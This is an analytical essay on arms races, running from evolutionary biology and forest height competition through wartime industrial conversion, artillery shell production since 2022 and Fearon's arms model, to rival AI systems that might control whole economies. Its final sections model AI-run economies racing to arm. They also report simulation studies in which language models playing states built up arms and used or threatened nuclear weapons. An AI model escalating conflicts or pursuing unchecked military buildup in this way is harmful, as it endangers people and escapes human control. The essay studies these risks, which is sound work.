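The zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs set out the standard account of evolutionary arms races in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). A race begins when an improvement in one lineage changes which traits help another lineage survive. If foxes become faster, fewer slow rabbits live to breed, so later generations of rabbits are faster too. Slow foxes then go hungry.

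Dawkins and Krebs sort these races by whether they take place within a species or between species, and by whether they are symmetric or asymmetric. A race is symmetric if both sides want the same thing and compete in the same way.

| | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Within a species | Males fighting for mates | Queen and worker ants, over investment in offspring |
| Between species | Probably unimportant, because competitors tend to diverge | Cuckoos and the birds that raise their young |

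Most arms races between states resemble fights between males of one species, since both sides want much the same things and buy similar weapons. Two competing species can often stop competing by eating different food, but two states that claim the same province usually have no similar alternative.

### Running for life and running for dinner

A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one misses a meal. Dawkins and Krebs called this difference the life-dinner principle and expected it to give prey an advantage in the arms race, because selection should act more strongly on the side with more to lose.

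McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, tested the argument with equations and found that it often fails. Prey usually outnumber predators, so an individual rabbit may seldom meet a fox, while every fox has to hunt. They measured selection by how much longer an animal would live if it did slightly better in these encounters. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

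b < (ap)² × (predators/prey) × (predator death rate/prey death rate)

Here a is the number of attacks each predator makes in a year, p is the share that succeed, and b measures how easily failed hunts starve a predator. The death rates cover only other causes, such as disease. If each predator makes ten attacks a year, half succeed, b is 1 and the two death rates are equal, prey face the stronger selection only when there are fewer than 25 of them per predator.

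In a second model, the faster animal wins each chase. Selection for speed is strongest when the two species are equally fast and weakens for both as one pulls ahead. If foxes are much faster than rabbits, for example, a slightly faster rabbit is still caught. The gap in speed therefore often stops changing. Both species continue to get faster, but only because being faster has no drawbacks in the model.

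McLean and colleagues also cite food-web studies in which consumers' traits typically evolved faster than those of the species they eat, the reverse of what the life-dinner principle would suggest. For states, this means that unequal stakes alone do not determine which side arms more. A country with a remote chance of losing everything may arm less than a rival that is sure to lose something smaller.

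### The race for light

A trait spreads if its carriers leave more offspring than others do, even if the whole population ends up worse off. Selection can therefore favour waste that benefits nobody. Biologists often call this a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's example of herders who each add animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it.

Forests are the most visible case. A hectare receives the same sunlight whether its trees are five metres tall or fifty, and trunks catch almost none of it. But a tree shorter than its neighbours stands in their shade. Falster and Westoby (2003) conclude in *Plant height and evolutionary games* that the vertical structure of the world's vegetation is inefficient for plant growth and can be understood as the outcome of arms races.

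Morris, Lundberg and Brown (2016), in *On strategies of plant behaviour*, start from the simplest version of the height game, in which a tree's best height is that of its neighbours plus just enough extra to reach the sun. If height had no drawbacks, trees would keep getting taller without limit. But a taller tree has to maintain more wood and lift its water further, so the race ends when the drawbacks of another metre outweigh the benefits.

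An example with invented numbers shows what sets the final height. Suppose each tree in a stand of equally tall trees captures 100 units of energy a year, and a trunk h metres tall uses 0.1h² of them. A tree slightly taller than its neighbours captures 4 extra units for each metre of its lead. In a stand 5 metres tall, an extra metre of trunk uses 1.1 more units, so taller trees spread. At 20 metres, it uses 4.1 more, which exceeds the gain of 4, so taller trees stop spreading. Each tree still captures 100 units, but its trunk now uses 40 of them instead of 2.5.

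| Extra energy per metre above the neighbours | Final height (m) | Share of energy spent on the trunk (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 |
| 6 | 30 | 90 |

When the gain from a small lead in height triples, the resources a tree puts into its trunk increase ninefold. A race can therefore have a definite end and still consume nearly everything the competitors produce.

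In an example by the ecologist Caroline Farrior in the University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants*, trees that share light completely keep getting taller until they have nothing left for reproduction. If each tree partly shades itself, a taller one gains only half as much light, 3 units instead of 6. The trunk then takes 22.5 per cent of the tree's resources instead of 90, and the race stops while the forest is still viable. In contest models, states likewise arm less when a rival can capture only part of what they produce.

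Real forests also contain shrubs and small trees that do not compete for height. In the 30-metre forest each tall tree has only 10 units left, so a shrub that lives on 15 units of filtered light and grows no trunk does better. In the simulations in *A tree's quest for light*, a young tree likewise does better to stay below the canopy and widen its crown once the canopy is high enough. Only one of the 14 models of the height game that Falster and Westoby reviewed predicted a lasting mixture of heights.

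### Dwarf wheat

Wheat plants also compete for light, and plant breeders have shown how much this competition reduced grain yields. In the mid-twentieth century they bred dwarf varieties that put less of their growth into stems. Grain rose from roughly 35 per cent of the plant's weight above ground to about 50 per cent in the best modern varieties. If total growth stayed the same, that change would raise the yield by a little over 40 per cent.

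Not all of this gain came from eliminating wasteful competition between plants. Tall wheat tends to fall over when farmers fertilize it heavily, so dwarf varieties also let them use more fertilizer. Breeders improved other traits in the same decades, and the long straw had some use, since farmers once valued it for bedding and thatch. Still, the older plants put a large part of their growth into stems they would not have needed if their neighbors had been equally short.

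Dwarf wheat could not have spread by natural selection, because a short plant among tall ones is shaded and leaves fewer seeds. It spread because farmers sowed whole fields with dwarf seed and kept taller competitors out, in effect enforcing a limit on height, as a disarmament agreement limits weapons.

### Soybeans that share soil

Roots compete for water and nutrients in much the same way. A new root collects some nutrients that no plant would otherwise have reached and takes others from a neighbour. The plant benefits from both, but the group benefits only from the first. If N plants share the soil, each keeps adding roots until

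(1/N) × H′ + ((N − 1)/N) × H/r = c

where r is the total amount of root, H is the total harvest of nutrients, H′ is the extra harvest from one more unit of root, and c is the cost of that unit. The group would do best to stop when H′ equals c. But because returns diminish, the average harvest per unit of root, H/r, is higher than H′, so the plants go past that point. With more neighbours, the average counts for more and the waste grows.

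In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001) tested this on soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants each had their own soil, while others grew in pairs that shared twice the space and nutrients, so only the sharing differed.

| Per plant | Own soil | Shared soil |
|---|---|---|
| Seed pods | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of a seed (g) | 0.205 | 0.195 |
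| Seed, the product of the three (g) | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Plants that shared soil grew 85 per cent more root than plants with their own soil, but produced less seed; the plants with their own soil produced 30 per cent more. Total growth did not differ, so competition changed only how the plants allocated it.

Early replications with the same design gave similar results, but critics then questioned the design. Each plant that shared a pot could send roots through twice as much soil, and plants may grow more root simply because they have more room. Semchenko and colleagues found in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition* (2007) that dividing a pot inhibited root growth through chemicals that the roots release, so confinement could explain part of the difference between the two groups. Murphy and Dudley's results are a more direct problem, because their soybeans grew more when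 they had root neighbours but devoted no less of that growth to reproduction.

Cabal (2022) defends the original design in *Root tragedy of the commons*. He argues that plants with their own soil show the root density that would be best for the group, so a higher density in shared soil is wasteful even if each plant can reach more soil. In his reworking of the model by Gersani and colleagues, two plants that share soil each end up with 31 per cent less net gain than a plant with its own soil, and ten that share each end up with 40 per cent less.

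The experiment is good evidence that shared soil can reduce seed production, but the size of the loss is uncertain and may depend on growing conditions. In a later experiment that Cabal cites, soybeans did not respond to neighbours across a permeable mesh, where chemical signals could pass but neither side drained the other's nutrients. He infers that the plants in shared soil were reacting to depleted soil, which would mean they overinvested without detecting a rival.

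### When competition takes nearly everything

In the extreme case of the root model, the plants already harvest every nutrient, so extra roots only redistribute the total. Two plants together then spend half of the harvest on competition, and ten spend 90 per cent, the same shares as in the contest between states over a fixed prize.

In Morris and colleagues' model, the number of plants can also change. Suppose the soil supplies 100 units of nutrients a year and each plant needs one unit to replace itself. Without competition, the soil could support 100 plants. With competition, it supports only ten, which together use 90 units to take nutrients from each other. Competition for light is more intense because the taller plant takes a disproportionate share. If a plant's share depends on the square of its investment in competing, the same resources support about two plants, and competition uses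 98 units. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why extreme competition for light produces a few large trees.

This comes close to total mobilization, but it depends on the plants multiplying until they have no surplus left. The number of states does not rise whenever existing states prosper.

### Weapons that settle and weapons that don't

Geoffrey Parker's *Arms races in evolution* (1983) examines when animal weapons reach a stable size. In his model, the better-armed animal wins a disputed resource without a damaging fight, and the burden a weapon places on its owner does not depend on the opponent's weapon. If every animal grows a weapon of exactly the size set by its genes, no stable size exists.

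Suppose males compete for a prize worth 10 offspring, and all carry identical weapons that reduce their offspring by 2. Each wins half his contests and averages 3 offspring. A male with a slightly larger weapon wins every time and has almost 8, so his type spreads. The same thing happens when weapons reduce offspring by 3, 4 or 5. Once the reduction exceeds 5, the average male would do better unarmed, but weapons keep growing until it nears 10, when a larger weapon no longer brings a net gain. Unarmed males can then take over, and weapons can start growing again.

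Parker found that chance usually stops this escalation. If food or illness makes weapon size vary among males with the same genes, investing slightly more in weapons only slightly improves the odds of winning, so a stable level of investment generally exists. In a version of the model where the burden of a weapon rises with the square of its size, halving this variation doubles the stable size and quadruples the burden. Chance restrains animals much as low decisiveness restrains states in contest models. Parker also expects males to accept more risk from their weapons when winning brings a larger harem.

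A male fiddler crab's weapon, an enlarged claw, can make up a third or more of his weight. He can't feed with it, so he gathers food with one claw, while a female uses two. Males with the claw tire sooner on a treadmill than males without it, so they probably find it harder to escape predators. The claw takes a far larger share of the crab's resources than most states give to arms in peacetime, although a share of body weight is not comparable to military spending as a share of GDP.

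Making fights more harmful to fitness does not reliably lead to smaller weapons. In the simulations of *Exaggerated evolution of male armaments via male–male competition*, it made weapons slightly larger when weapon size rose steeply with body size, but did not always do so in other cases. Weapons can also shrink without any agreement between rivals. *Evolutionary Arms Race and Disarmament* (Kisdi 2008) describes mutual disarming in a population with two types of competitor. If the larger type would still win almost every contest after becoming smaller, it loses little by shrinking and avoids some of the burden of its size.

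Dawkins and Krebs list other possible outcomes. One side may drive the other extinct, or one may reach its best design and prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a level that suits them, as flowers and bees have, or the race may cycle indefinitely. They also conclude that a runaway race "might eventually hasten extinction of the lineage", as quoted in *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008) on the blog Evilutionary Biologist. Selection would not prevent this, because it favours the better-armed individual even while the whole population declines.

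### How far states resemble organisms

States and organisms both have limited resources to put into weapons, and for both the value of a weapon can depend on what others have. In each case, competition stops when the next increase would do more harm than good. Biological examples show that this limit alone does little to keep the share of resources spent on weapons low, since the balance can lie at 10 per cent or at 90.

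Unlike a tree, a state can also decide against an arms increase because it expects its rival to respond. It can offer to cut its arms if the other side does, and check whether it has. Cabal argues that plants could avoid overproducing roots only if they had detailed information about how much their neighbours gained from theirs. Governments often have detailed information about each other's forces, though secrecy limits it.

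Restraint also has different consequences for plants and states. A short plant among tall ones leaves few descendants, so shortness disappears from the population. The United States spent very little on arms for most of the 1930s, but it survived and went on to outproduce every other country. Selection acts on states only when weak ones disappear. This has rarely happened since 1945, but it happened repeatedly as Qin conquered the other Chinese states.

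## How fast an economy can turn to arms

The United States could keep small forces in the 1930s because it had time to build large ones. A country with less time has to keep more arms ready. The amount it needs depends on how fast it and its rival can switch production to weapons, and on how soon each would notice that the other had begun.

### The American conversion of 1940–43

By Harrison's figures, the American military burden rose from 2 per cent in 1940 to 11 per cent in 1941, 31 per cent in 1942 and 42 per cent in 1943. Congress voted the first very large sums in the summer of 1940, after Germany had defeated France, so the country took about three years to get from the first big orders to the peak.

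Single factories could be quicker. Chrysler agreed in August 1940 to build a tank plant on farmland outside Detroit, and it finished its first trial tanks the following April. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, completed the first bomber in the autumn of 1942, and reached about one an hour only in 1944. The existing car plants were the last to convert to arms production. Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, proposed in December 1940 to use their idle capacity to make 500 aircraft a day. The manufacturers replied that few of their machines were suitable, and kept making cars until the government stopped them in February 1942.

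Much of the delay came from having to build machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal. A factory can't make gun barrels in quantity until another factory has made the lathes. American output of machine tools rose from about $200 million in 1939 to $1.3 billion in 1942 and then fell, while arms output kept rising until late 1943.

The United States also had advantages that few countries have had. Millions of its workers were unemployed in 1940, and British and French orders had already paid for larger aircraft plants. No enemy army could reach it, whereas France bordered Germany and fell within six weeks of the German invasion.

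### Britain's shadow factories

Britain tried to shorten the delay by building factories before it needed them. From 1936 the Air Ministry paid for "shadow factories", which car makers ran alongside their own works. Several firms each made some parts of an aircraft engine, so they would have the tools and trained workers when war came.

The Castle Bromwich factory near Birmingham took two years to produce its first Spitfires. Work on it began in the summer of 1938, and in 1939 the government ordered 1,000 Spitfires from it. By May 1940 it had not finished one, and the government transferred it from the car maker Lord Nuffield to Vickers, an experienced aircraft firm. The first Spitfires came out in June. The factory eventually built more than half of all Spitfires, but it contributed very little to the Battle of Britain that summer.

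### Shells since 2022

Since 2022, governments have tried to expand artillery shell production while leaving most of the economy at peace. Before its expansion, the United States made 14,000 standard 155 mm shells a month, and it aimed to make 100,000 by October 2025. By March 2026 it had reached 36,000, according to an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general reported in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. The army confirmed that the figure still held in July, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. At that rate, the United States would need more than eight years to replace the 3.6 million shells it has given away, sold or fired since the war in Ukraine began.

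The main obstacle was the steel body of the shell, which one factory forges and another fills with explosive and packs. The army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, that was supposed to forge 30,000 bodies a month. To save time, the contractor adapted machines designed for an older shell, but more than three years after the first order the plant had not made any acceptable bodies. The other plants together can supply only 71,000 a month. The army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but unless something else changes, it will have bodies for only about half of them. Under a new agreement, Mesquite would make 20,000 bodies a month and other suppliers 9,000. That would bring the total to 100,000 a month, the original target, but Portal Obronny expects the other suppliers' share only by the end of 2028.

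Peck (2026) reports another failure besides Mesquite in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*: the contractor has delivered 1.5 per cent of the shells due between 2021 and 2026.

France has doubled its annual output of 155 mm shells since 2022, to 60,000, and wants to make 150,000 in 2029. But the only French firm that can forge the shell bodies went into receivership in October, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). Europe now makes more than two million shells a year, according to the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, quoted in LB.ua's *Комісар ЄС з оборони* (2026). That would meet the European Commission's goal for the end of 2025, though the figure is his own and he gave no breakdown. Because explosives remain scarce, the EU awarded €168 million in October to expand production of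 explosives and propellants, with results due from 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU invests €168 million to slash weapons manufacturing delays by 90%* (2026) reports.

Russia has expanded fastest. Dagens' *Russia not seeking peace* cites an Estonian intelligence estimate that Russian factories made 3.5 million rounds in 2023, 4.5 million in 2024 and about 7 million in 2025, seventeen times as many as in 2021. These totals include mortar rounds and rockets, so the 3.4 million howitzer shells are the closest match to Western 155 mm production.

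| Producer | Before the expansion (rounds a year) | Latest (rounds a year) | Target (rounds a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 155 mm | 168,000 | 432,000 (July 2026) | 1.2 million by October 2025 |
| France, 155 mm | 30,000 (2022) | 60,000 (2026) | 150,000 in 2029 |
| Europe, 155 mm | no figure | over 2 million (early 2026) | 2 million by the end of 2025 |
| Russia, all types | about 400,000, if the seventeenfold rise is right | 7 million (2025) | none published |

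The estimate of a seventeenfold rise may be too high. *Explosive growth* (Zayakin, 2026) estimates from freight data that Russia's output of explosives has only tripled since before the war. Both estimates could be right if most of the prewar explosives went into mining or bombs, but the gap is large. Russia also depends on imports. About half the ammunition it fired at Ukraine in the second half of 2025 came from North Korea, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia has increased its production of shells*.

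Cazalet (2026), in *Russia's munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, expects the slowest part of Russia's industrial system to limit its munitions output. For shells, that could be nitric acid, since a single plant makes one of the acid mixtures the explosives need. In the United States and France, it is the forging of steel shell bodies. Spending more elsewhere in the chain does not produce more shells.

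These delays do not show how fast a rich country could convert if it had to. The United States spent $4.5 billion on making 155 mm shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026), or less than 0.005 per cent of its output a year. It did not close any car plants to make them. *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in November that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking production to what it needed. The slow growth therefore reflects weak effort and poor planning as well as the physical difficulty of making shells.

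### How large a standing force must be

Fearon's model of accumulating arms shows how the speed of production affects the forces that rivals need in peacetime. Two equal states start with no arms. In each round, a state can add one unit of arms or save the money. It then sees what the other has done and decides whether to attack. Arms last for ever. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as the defender, so a high m favours the defender.

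Suppose both states hold *a* units of arms, and a state needs at least *m* times its rival's arms to win. If one state adds a unit and the other doesn't, it still can't win as long as *a* + 1 < *ma*, or equivalently *a* > 1/(*m* − 1). Both states therefore build to the smallest whole number above 1/(*m* − 1) and stop, provided that they value conquest enough to threaten each other and that a build-up is not so expensive that they would rather fight at once. They can stop there because one more unit adds proportionally less to a large stock than to a small one.

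Fearon notes that the arms level also rises with the amount a state can build before the other reacts. By the same algebra, if a state can add J units in that time, peace requires *a* + J < m*a*, or *a* > J/(m − 1).

| Force ratio an attacker needs (m) | Units each state needs, J = 1 | J = 5 | J = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 11 | 41 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 51 | 201 |

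J is the rate of production multiplied by the time the rival takes to respond. If shells were all that mattered, a country that made 36,000 a month for six months before its rival responded would have 216,000 more. With m at 1.5, each side would need a stock of more than 432,000 to be safe. If production were 100,000 a month, each would need more than 1.2 million.

When m is exactly 1, any lead is enough to win, and Fearon finds that both states add one unit every round forever without fighting. Their stocks grow without limit, but the race does not spiral toward total mobilization because each state buys only one unit per round.

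A lead in arms is most dangerous early on, when both states have few. With m at 1.5, a state with two units can defeat a rival with one, but a state with five can't defeat a rival with four. It would need six, and the rival has a round to prevent that. In a version of Fearon's model where more arms raise the chance of winning but don't guarantee it, doubling decisiveness raises the peaceful level from three units to six. Two states that each start with three units or fewer then prefer an immediate war at even odds to the cost of building up to six.

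### Growth and the response lag

Fearon's model leaves out economic growth, which gives a government a reason to delay arming. The calculations that follow illustrate this and are not his. A unit of output invested at a growth rate g for H years becomes e^(gH) units, where e is about 2.72. A government that buys a warship today therefore gives up e^(gH) warships H years later.

If an economy grows at 3 per cent a year, compounded continuously, a government that could build 100 warships now could build 106 by waiting two years, a small gain for two years of being weaker. At 30 per cent, it could build 182 after two years and 448 after five. The faster an economy grows, the more warships a government gives up by arming early, and the weapons it builds early also go out of date.

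But a rival can use the same growth. If its strength grows at rate g for a lag of L years while the other side stands still, that strength multiplies by e^(gL). Two sides that started equal stay safe only if this factor is below m, so L must be less than ln(m)/g, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Force ratio an attacker needs (m) | Longest safe lag at 3% growth (years) | At 10% (years) | At 30% (years) |
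|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 23 | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 37 | 11 | 3.7 |

At ordinary growth rates, a government could wait more than a decade to respond and still be safe at m = 1.5. An automated economy that doubled within a year would leave it only months to respond.

The 3 per cent column understates the danger, because a government can raise arms production much faster than its economy grows. The American burden multiplied by 21 between 1940 and 1943, an average continuously compounded rate of about 100 per cent a year. If military strength had risen at that rate against a passive rival, the longest safe lag at m = 1.5 would have been about five months. In existing economies, the danger therefore comes far more from converting production to arms than from economic growth.

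Growth creates a different problem if arms production compounds, with each factory building more factories. In that case, a larger starting force offers no protection, because the rival's force is also larger and multiplies by the same factor, so only a shorter lag helps.

### When speed allows small forces

Rapid conversion can lower or raise the peacetime burden, depending on how soon rivals respond. Suppose two economies are equal, m is 1.5, weapons last ten years, and each government can turn some share of output to arms from the first day of a build-up. The required stock is then J/(m − 1), and the lowest burden that can maintain it is the share of output needed to replace a tenth of it each year.

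| Output available for a build-up (%) | Response lag | Stock each side needs (months of output) | Burden of replacing it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 month | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 year | 2.4 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 month | 2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1 year | 24 | 20 |

If each side can respond within a month, even two economies that could switch entirely to arms at once can keep arms spending below 2 per cent of output. They can invest the rest and arm only if the other does. If the response takes a year, they need to spend 20 per cent, about what the most heavily armed states have spent in peacetime. Factories that are slow to switch to arms give some protection against a rival arming in secret, because it can't build much before somebody notices.

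Buildups of some weapons have become easier for rivals to notice. In 2021 researchers found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite photographs while the country was still building them. But a photograph of a closed silo doesn't show whether it contains a missile, and a rival that notices a buildup still needs time to respond, as Britain did with its bomber programme in 1938.

Fearon's account of arms control fits this. Two states can't safely agree to hold fewer arms than they need to deter a break-out. But they can agree to monitor each other, which reduces how much either could build before the other responds, and so reduces the arms each needs to be safe.

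He also finds that when neither state knows whether the other wants conquest, better monitoring can make a state that wants only security start arming sooner, though it stops at a lower level. Better monitoring shortens each round of arming and so makes it cheaper, which gives such a state less reason to wait for evidence. It then arms as readily as an aggressive state would.

### Keeping the factory instead of the weapon

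A government that is confident it will have warning of a war can keep idle factories instead of large stocks of munitions. *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble* (Chambers, 2026) describes a new American plant that can fill 12,000 shells a month and cost the army $36 million to set up. If a shell costs $3,000, buying a year's output from that plant to store would cost $432 million. The idle plant is far cheaper, but it can't fill shells without steel bodies, explosives and trained workers, and the government would discover any shortage of these only when it tried to start production.

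Nuclear strategists have argued for decades about an extreme version of this policy. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that disarmed countries would still know how to make weapons, so in a serious crisis they would race to rearm, and the first to finish might win. In his 2009 essay *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* he imagined several countries with plans to rebuild their bombs at very short notice and to strike each other's nuclear plants first, which would make every crisis a nuclear crisis.

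Michael Mazarr was more hopeful in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995). He proposed that nuclear powers take their weapons apart and keep the ability to put them back together. A country that reassembled its bombs would gain little if its rivals could soon do the same, so the ability to rebuild would deter an attack. Accidents and sudden strikes would also become less likely.

In Fearon's model, Schelling is right about a world that starts with no weapons, because one unit against none wins at any value of m. But the model assumes that the leader can use its advantage before the other side catches up. A country that finished ten bombs first could use that advantage if its rival kept everything needed to rebuild at three known sites, but probably not if the parts were spread across hundreds of protected places. Mazarr's proposal therefore requires countries to let inspectors see enough to give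 early warning of rebuilding, without showing a rival exactly where to strike.

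## Rival AI systems that reinvest almost at once

In every arms race between states, people ran the factories, and converting them to a new product took months or years. This section is about competing AI systems that each control mines, power stations, factories and computers, and can put nearly everything they produce into more capacity with little delay. Each system might act for a government, a company or nobody. Whether such rivals would move toward total mobilization depends on which of the restraints on past arms races would still apply.

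### How far away this is

No AI system runs an economy today. This kind of reinvestment has gone furthest in AI research, where developers use AI systems to build better ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether this loop can already speed itself up without more people or computers. They multiply three quantities: the effect of extra research effort on algorithms, the effect of better AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on AI. If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating by itself. The test has the same form as Richardson's condition for a runaway arms race.

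Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at about 1 and the effect of better algorithms at about 6.5, measuring AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying these two figures by the gain in research productivity per index point gives a product above one only if that gain is at least 15 per cent. Models from the AI company Anthropic have gained 16 points since February 2025, and its engineers reported that using them made their work four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point, which gives a product a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising. On this rough estimate, the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it could soon.

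Better algorithms might be of little use without more computers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising once algorithms have outrun the computing power available to train new models. More computing power requires chips, electricity and money, and AI companies still get most of their money from investors, who may stop funding them.

Physical production is further behind. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average. One component, the high-precision gear unit in a robot's joints, limits production of humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current production. Total output can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. A shortage of steel shell bodies has held back Western production of artillery shells in the same way.

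### How fast such an economy might double

Estimates for a fully automated economy are much higher. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder estimates that an economy could double roughly once a year if labour cost nothing. He bases this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he argues that labour would become this cheap because an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

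If labour is free and all output goes into new equipment, output doubles in about 0.7 of the time that equipment takes to produce goods worth its own cost. A country whose buildings and machines are worth three years of output would therefore need about two years to double its output, even if its people consumed nothing and nothing wore out. Doubling every year would require equipment that pays for itself in 17 months, and doubling every month would require equipment that does so in about six weeks.

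In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. They expect three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories that copy themselves, and finally builds things with atomic precision. Hadshar and Davidson's earlier essay, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), treats how fast living things reproduce as an upper limit on industrial growth. One reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest design, just as a cheetah's speed does not limit a robot's. Another critic argued that the best workers may be many times better than the average, in which case AI could raise human output by more than the essay assumes.

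Both objections would make growth faster, but there are also reasons to expect slower growth. The person who reposted the interview by Moorhouse (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible, but that Binder has said very little about how likely it is. The comparison with living things has a similar weakness, because a bacterium copies itself from simple chemicals around it, while a chip factory needs thousands of specialized parts from other firms. Of these doubling times, only the three-year figure for robots was measured.

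### Eighteen days to respond

Monthly doubling lies between Binder's estimate and the fastest ones. At that rate, the formula gives a longest safe response lag of about 18 days if an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength. The table gives the lag for other cases, assuming the two sides start equal and the defender does not grow.

| Doubling time | Longest safe lag if an attacker needs 1.1 times the defender's strength | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |
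|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (robot output now) | 5 months | 21 months | 3 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 year | 50 days | 7 months | 1 year | 19 months |
| 1 month | 4 days | 18 days | 1 month | 48 days |
| 1 week | 1 day | 4 days | 1 week | 11 days |

Inskip's first review of British rearmament took about half a year. An economy that doubled every month would grow 64-fold in that time. Governments could hardly debate a response in 18 days, so they would have to either choose one in advance or leave the decision to their own AI systems. An automatic response would be fast enough, but a false alarm could then start a race that neither side wanted.

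A defender that keeps growing has more time, because the difference in growth rates determines how fast its rival pulls ahead. If the defender grew 80 per cent as fast as its rival, it would have about three months before the rival was 1.5 times as strong.

### Which restraints would survive

Voters and lenders restrain AI development today. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But a system that owned its factories and power stations would not have to tax or borrow, so voters could restrain it only through whatever legal or physical control they still had. Voters might also restrain only one side. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. If so, opposition in democracies would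 determine who led the race without slowing it much.

Fatigue would nearly disappear, because machines need only energy and repairs, whereas North Korea had to feed its people. If equipment lasted ten years and produced its own value in output every six weeks, replacing it would take little more than 1 per cent of output. Almost all the rest could go to arms, a far higher share than in any human economy.

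The value of growth would restrain arms spending much more than it does now, at least for a time. An economy that doubled every month and spent nothing on arms would be 4,096 times its original size after a year. If it spent a fifth of its output on arms throughout, it would be only 776 times as large. Early arms spending would therefore sacrifice far more growth than Eisenhower feared losing.

But this restraint would postpone military spending more than prevent it. Suppose a system knew that war would come in exactly one year and wanted as many weapons as possible by then. It would do best to reinvest all its output until about six weeks before the war and then spend all of it on arms, so its military burden would jump from zero to 100 per cent. This would produce nearly eight times as many weapons as spending a steady fifth of output on arms. If the system did not know when war would come,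 it would have no obvious moment to switch, and it could keep reinvesting only as long as it was sure of noticing when its rival switched.

The restraint also depends on arms being distinct from investment. In the growth model of *The Economics of War* (2026), military spending above a certain share of output slows growth by displacing civilian investment. Spending on a computer that designs both factories and weapons displaces much less. If a rival saw every new factory as a possible arms plant, ordinary expansion would look like arming. Military spending could then stay near zero as a share of output while each system, fearing the other, reinvested everything it produced, leaving nothing for consumption.

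Diminishing returns would still apply only to weapons that the rival's growth could not cancel. A rival that doubled its interceptors every month would have over 4,000 times as many after a year, so a deterrent that was ample in January might be useless by December. But Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) presents simple models of invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. If that applied here, very large AI economies would be hard to conquer, and the most dangerous period would come before they grew that large.

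Watching a rival would become more important and, in some ways, more difficult. Satellites can photograph a new power station, but they can't show what the computers connected to it are doing. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how AI companies divide their research spending between people and computing. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A rival that had to wait for such an announcement would far exceed an 18-day limit, although an intelligence service might have noticed the change sooner, and AI systems might watch each other much better than people can.

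### How language models have behaved as rivals

Several researchers have made language models play hostile states. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of the same model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each copy chose among 27 actions, including trade agreements, disarmament, arms buildups and nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. Military capacity rose for every model in every scenario.

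This experiment is the closest to an arms race, but the models are now old, and it measured capacity in points, not as a share of output. Fourteen turns are also too few to show where the increase would have stopped. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), in a case adapted from a report by Hammond and colleagues, stresses that arms-race behaviour appeared even from neutral starting conditions. The neutral scenario was not entirely neutral, because although it began without an attack, its instructions gave some countries the aim of changing the world order.

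Later experiments mostly concern crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, although *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats. No model gave in, and opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

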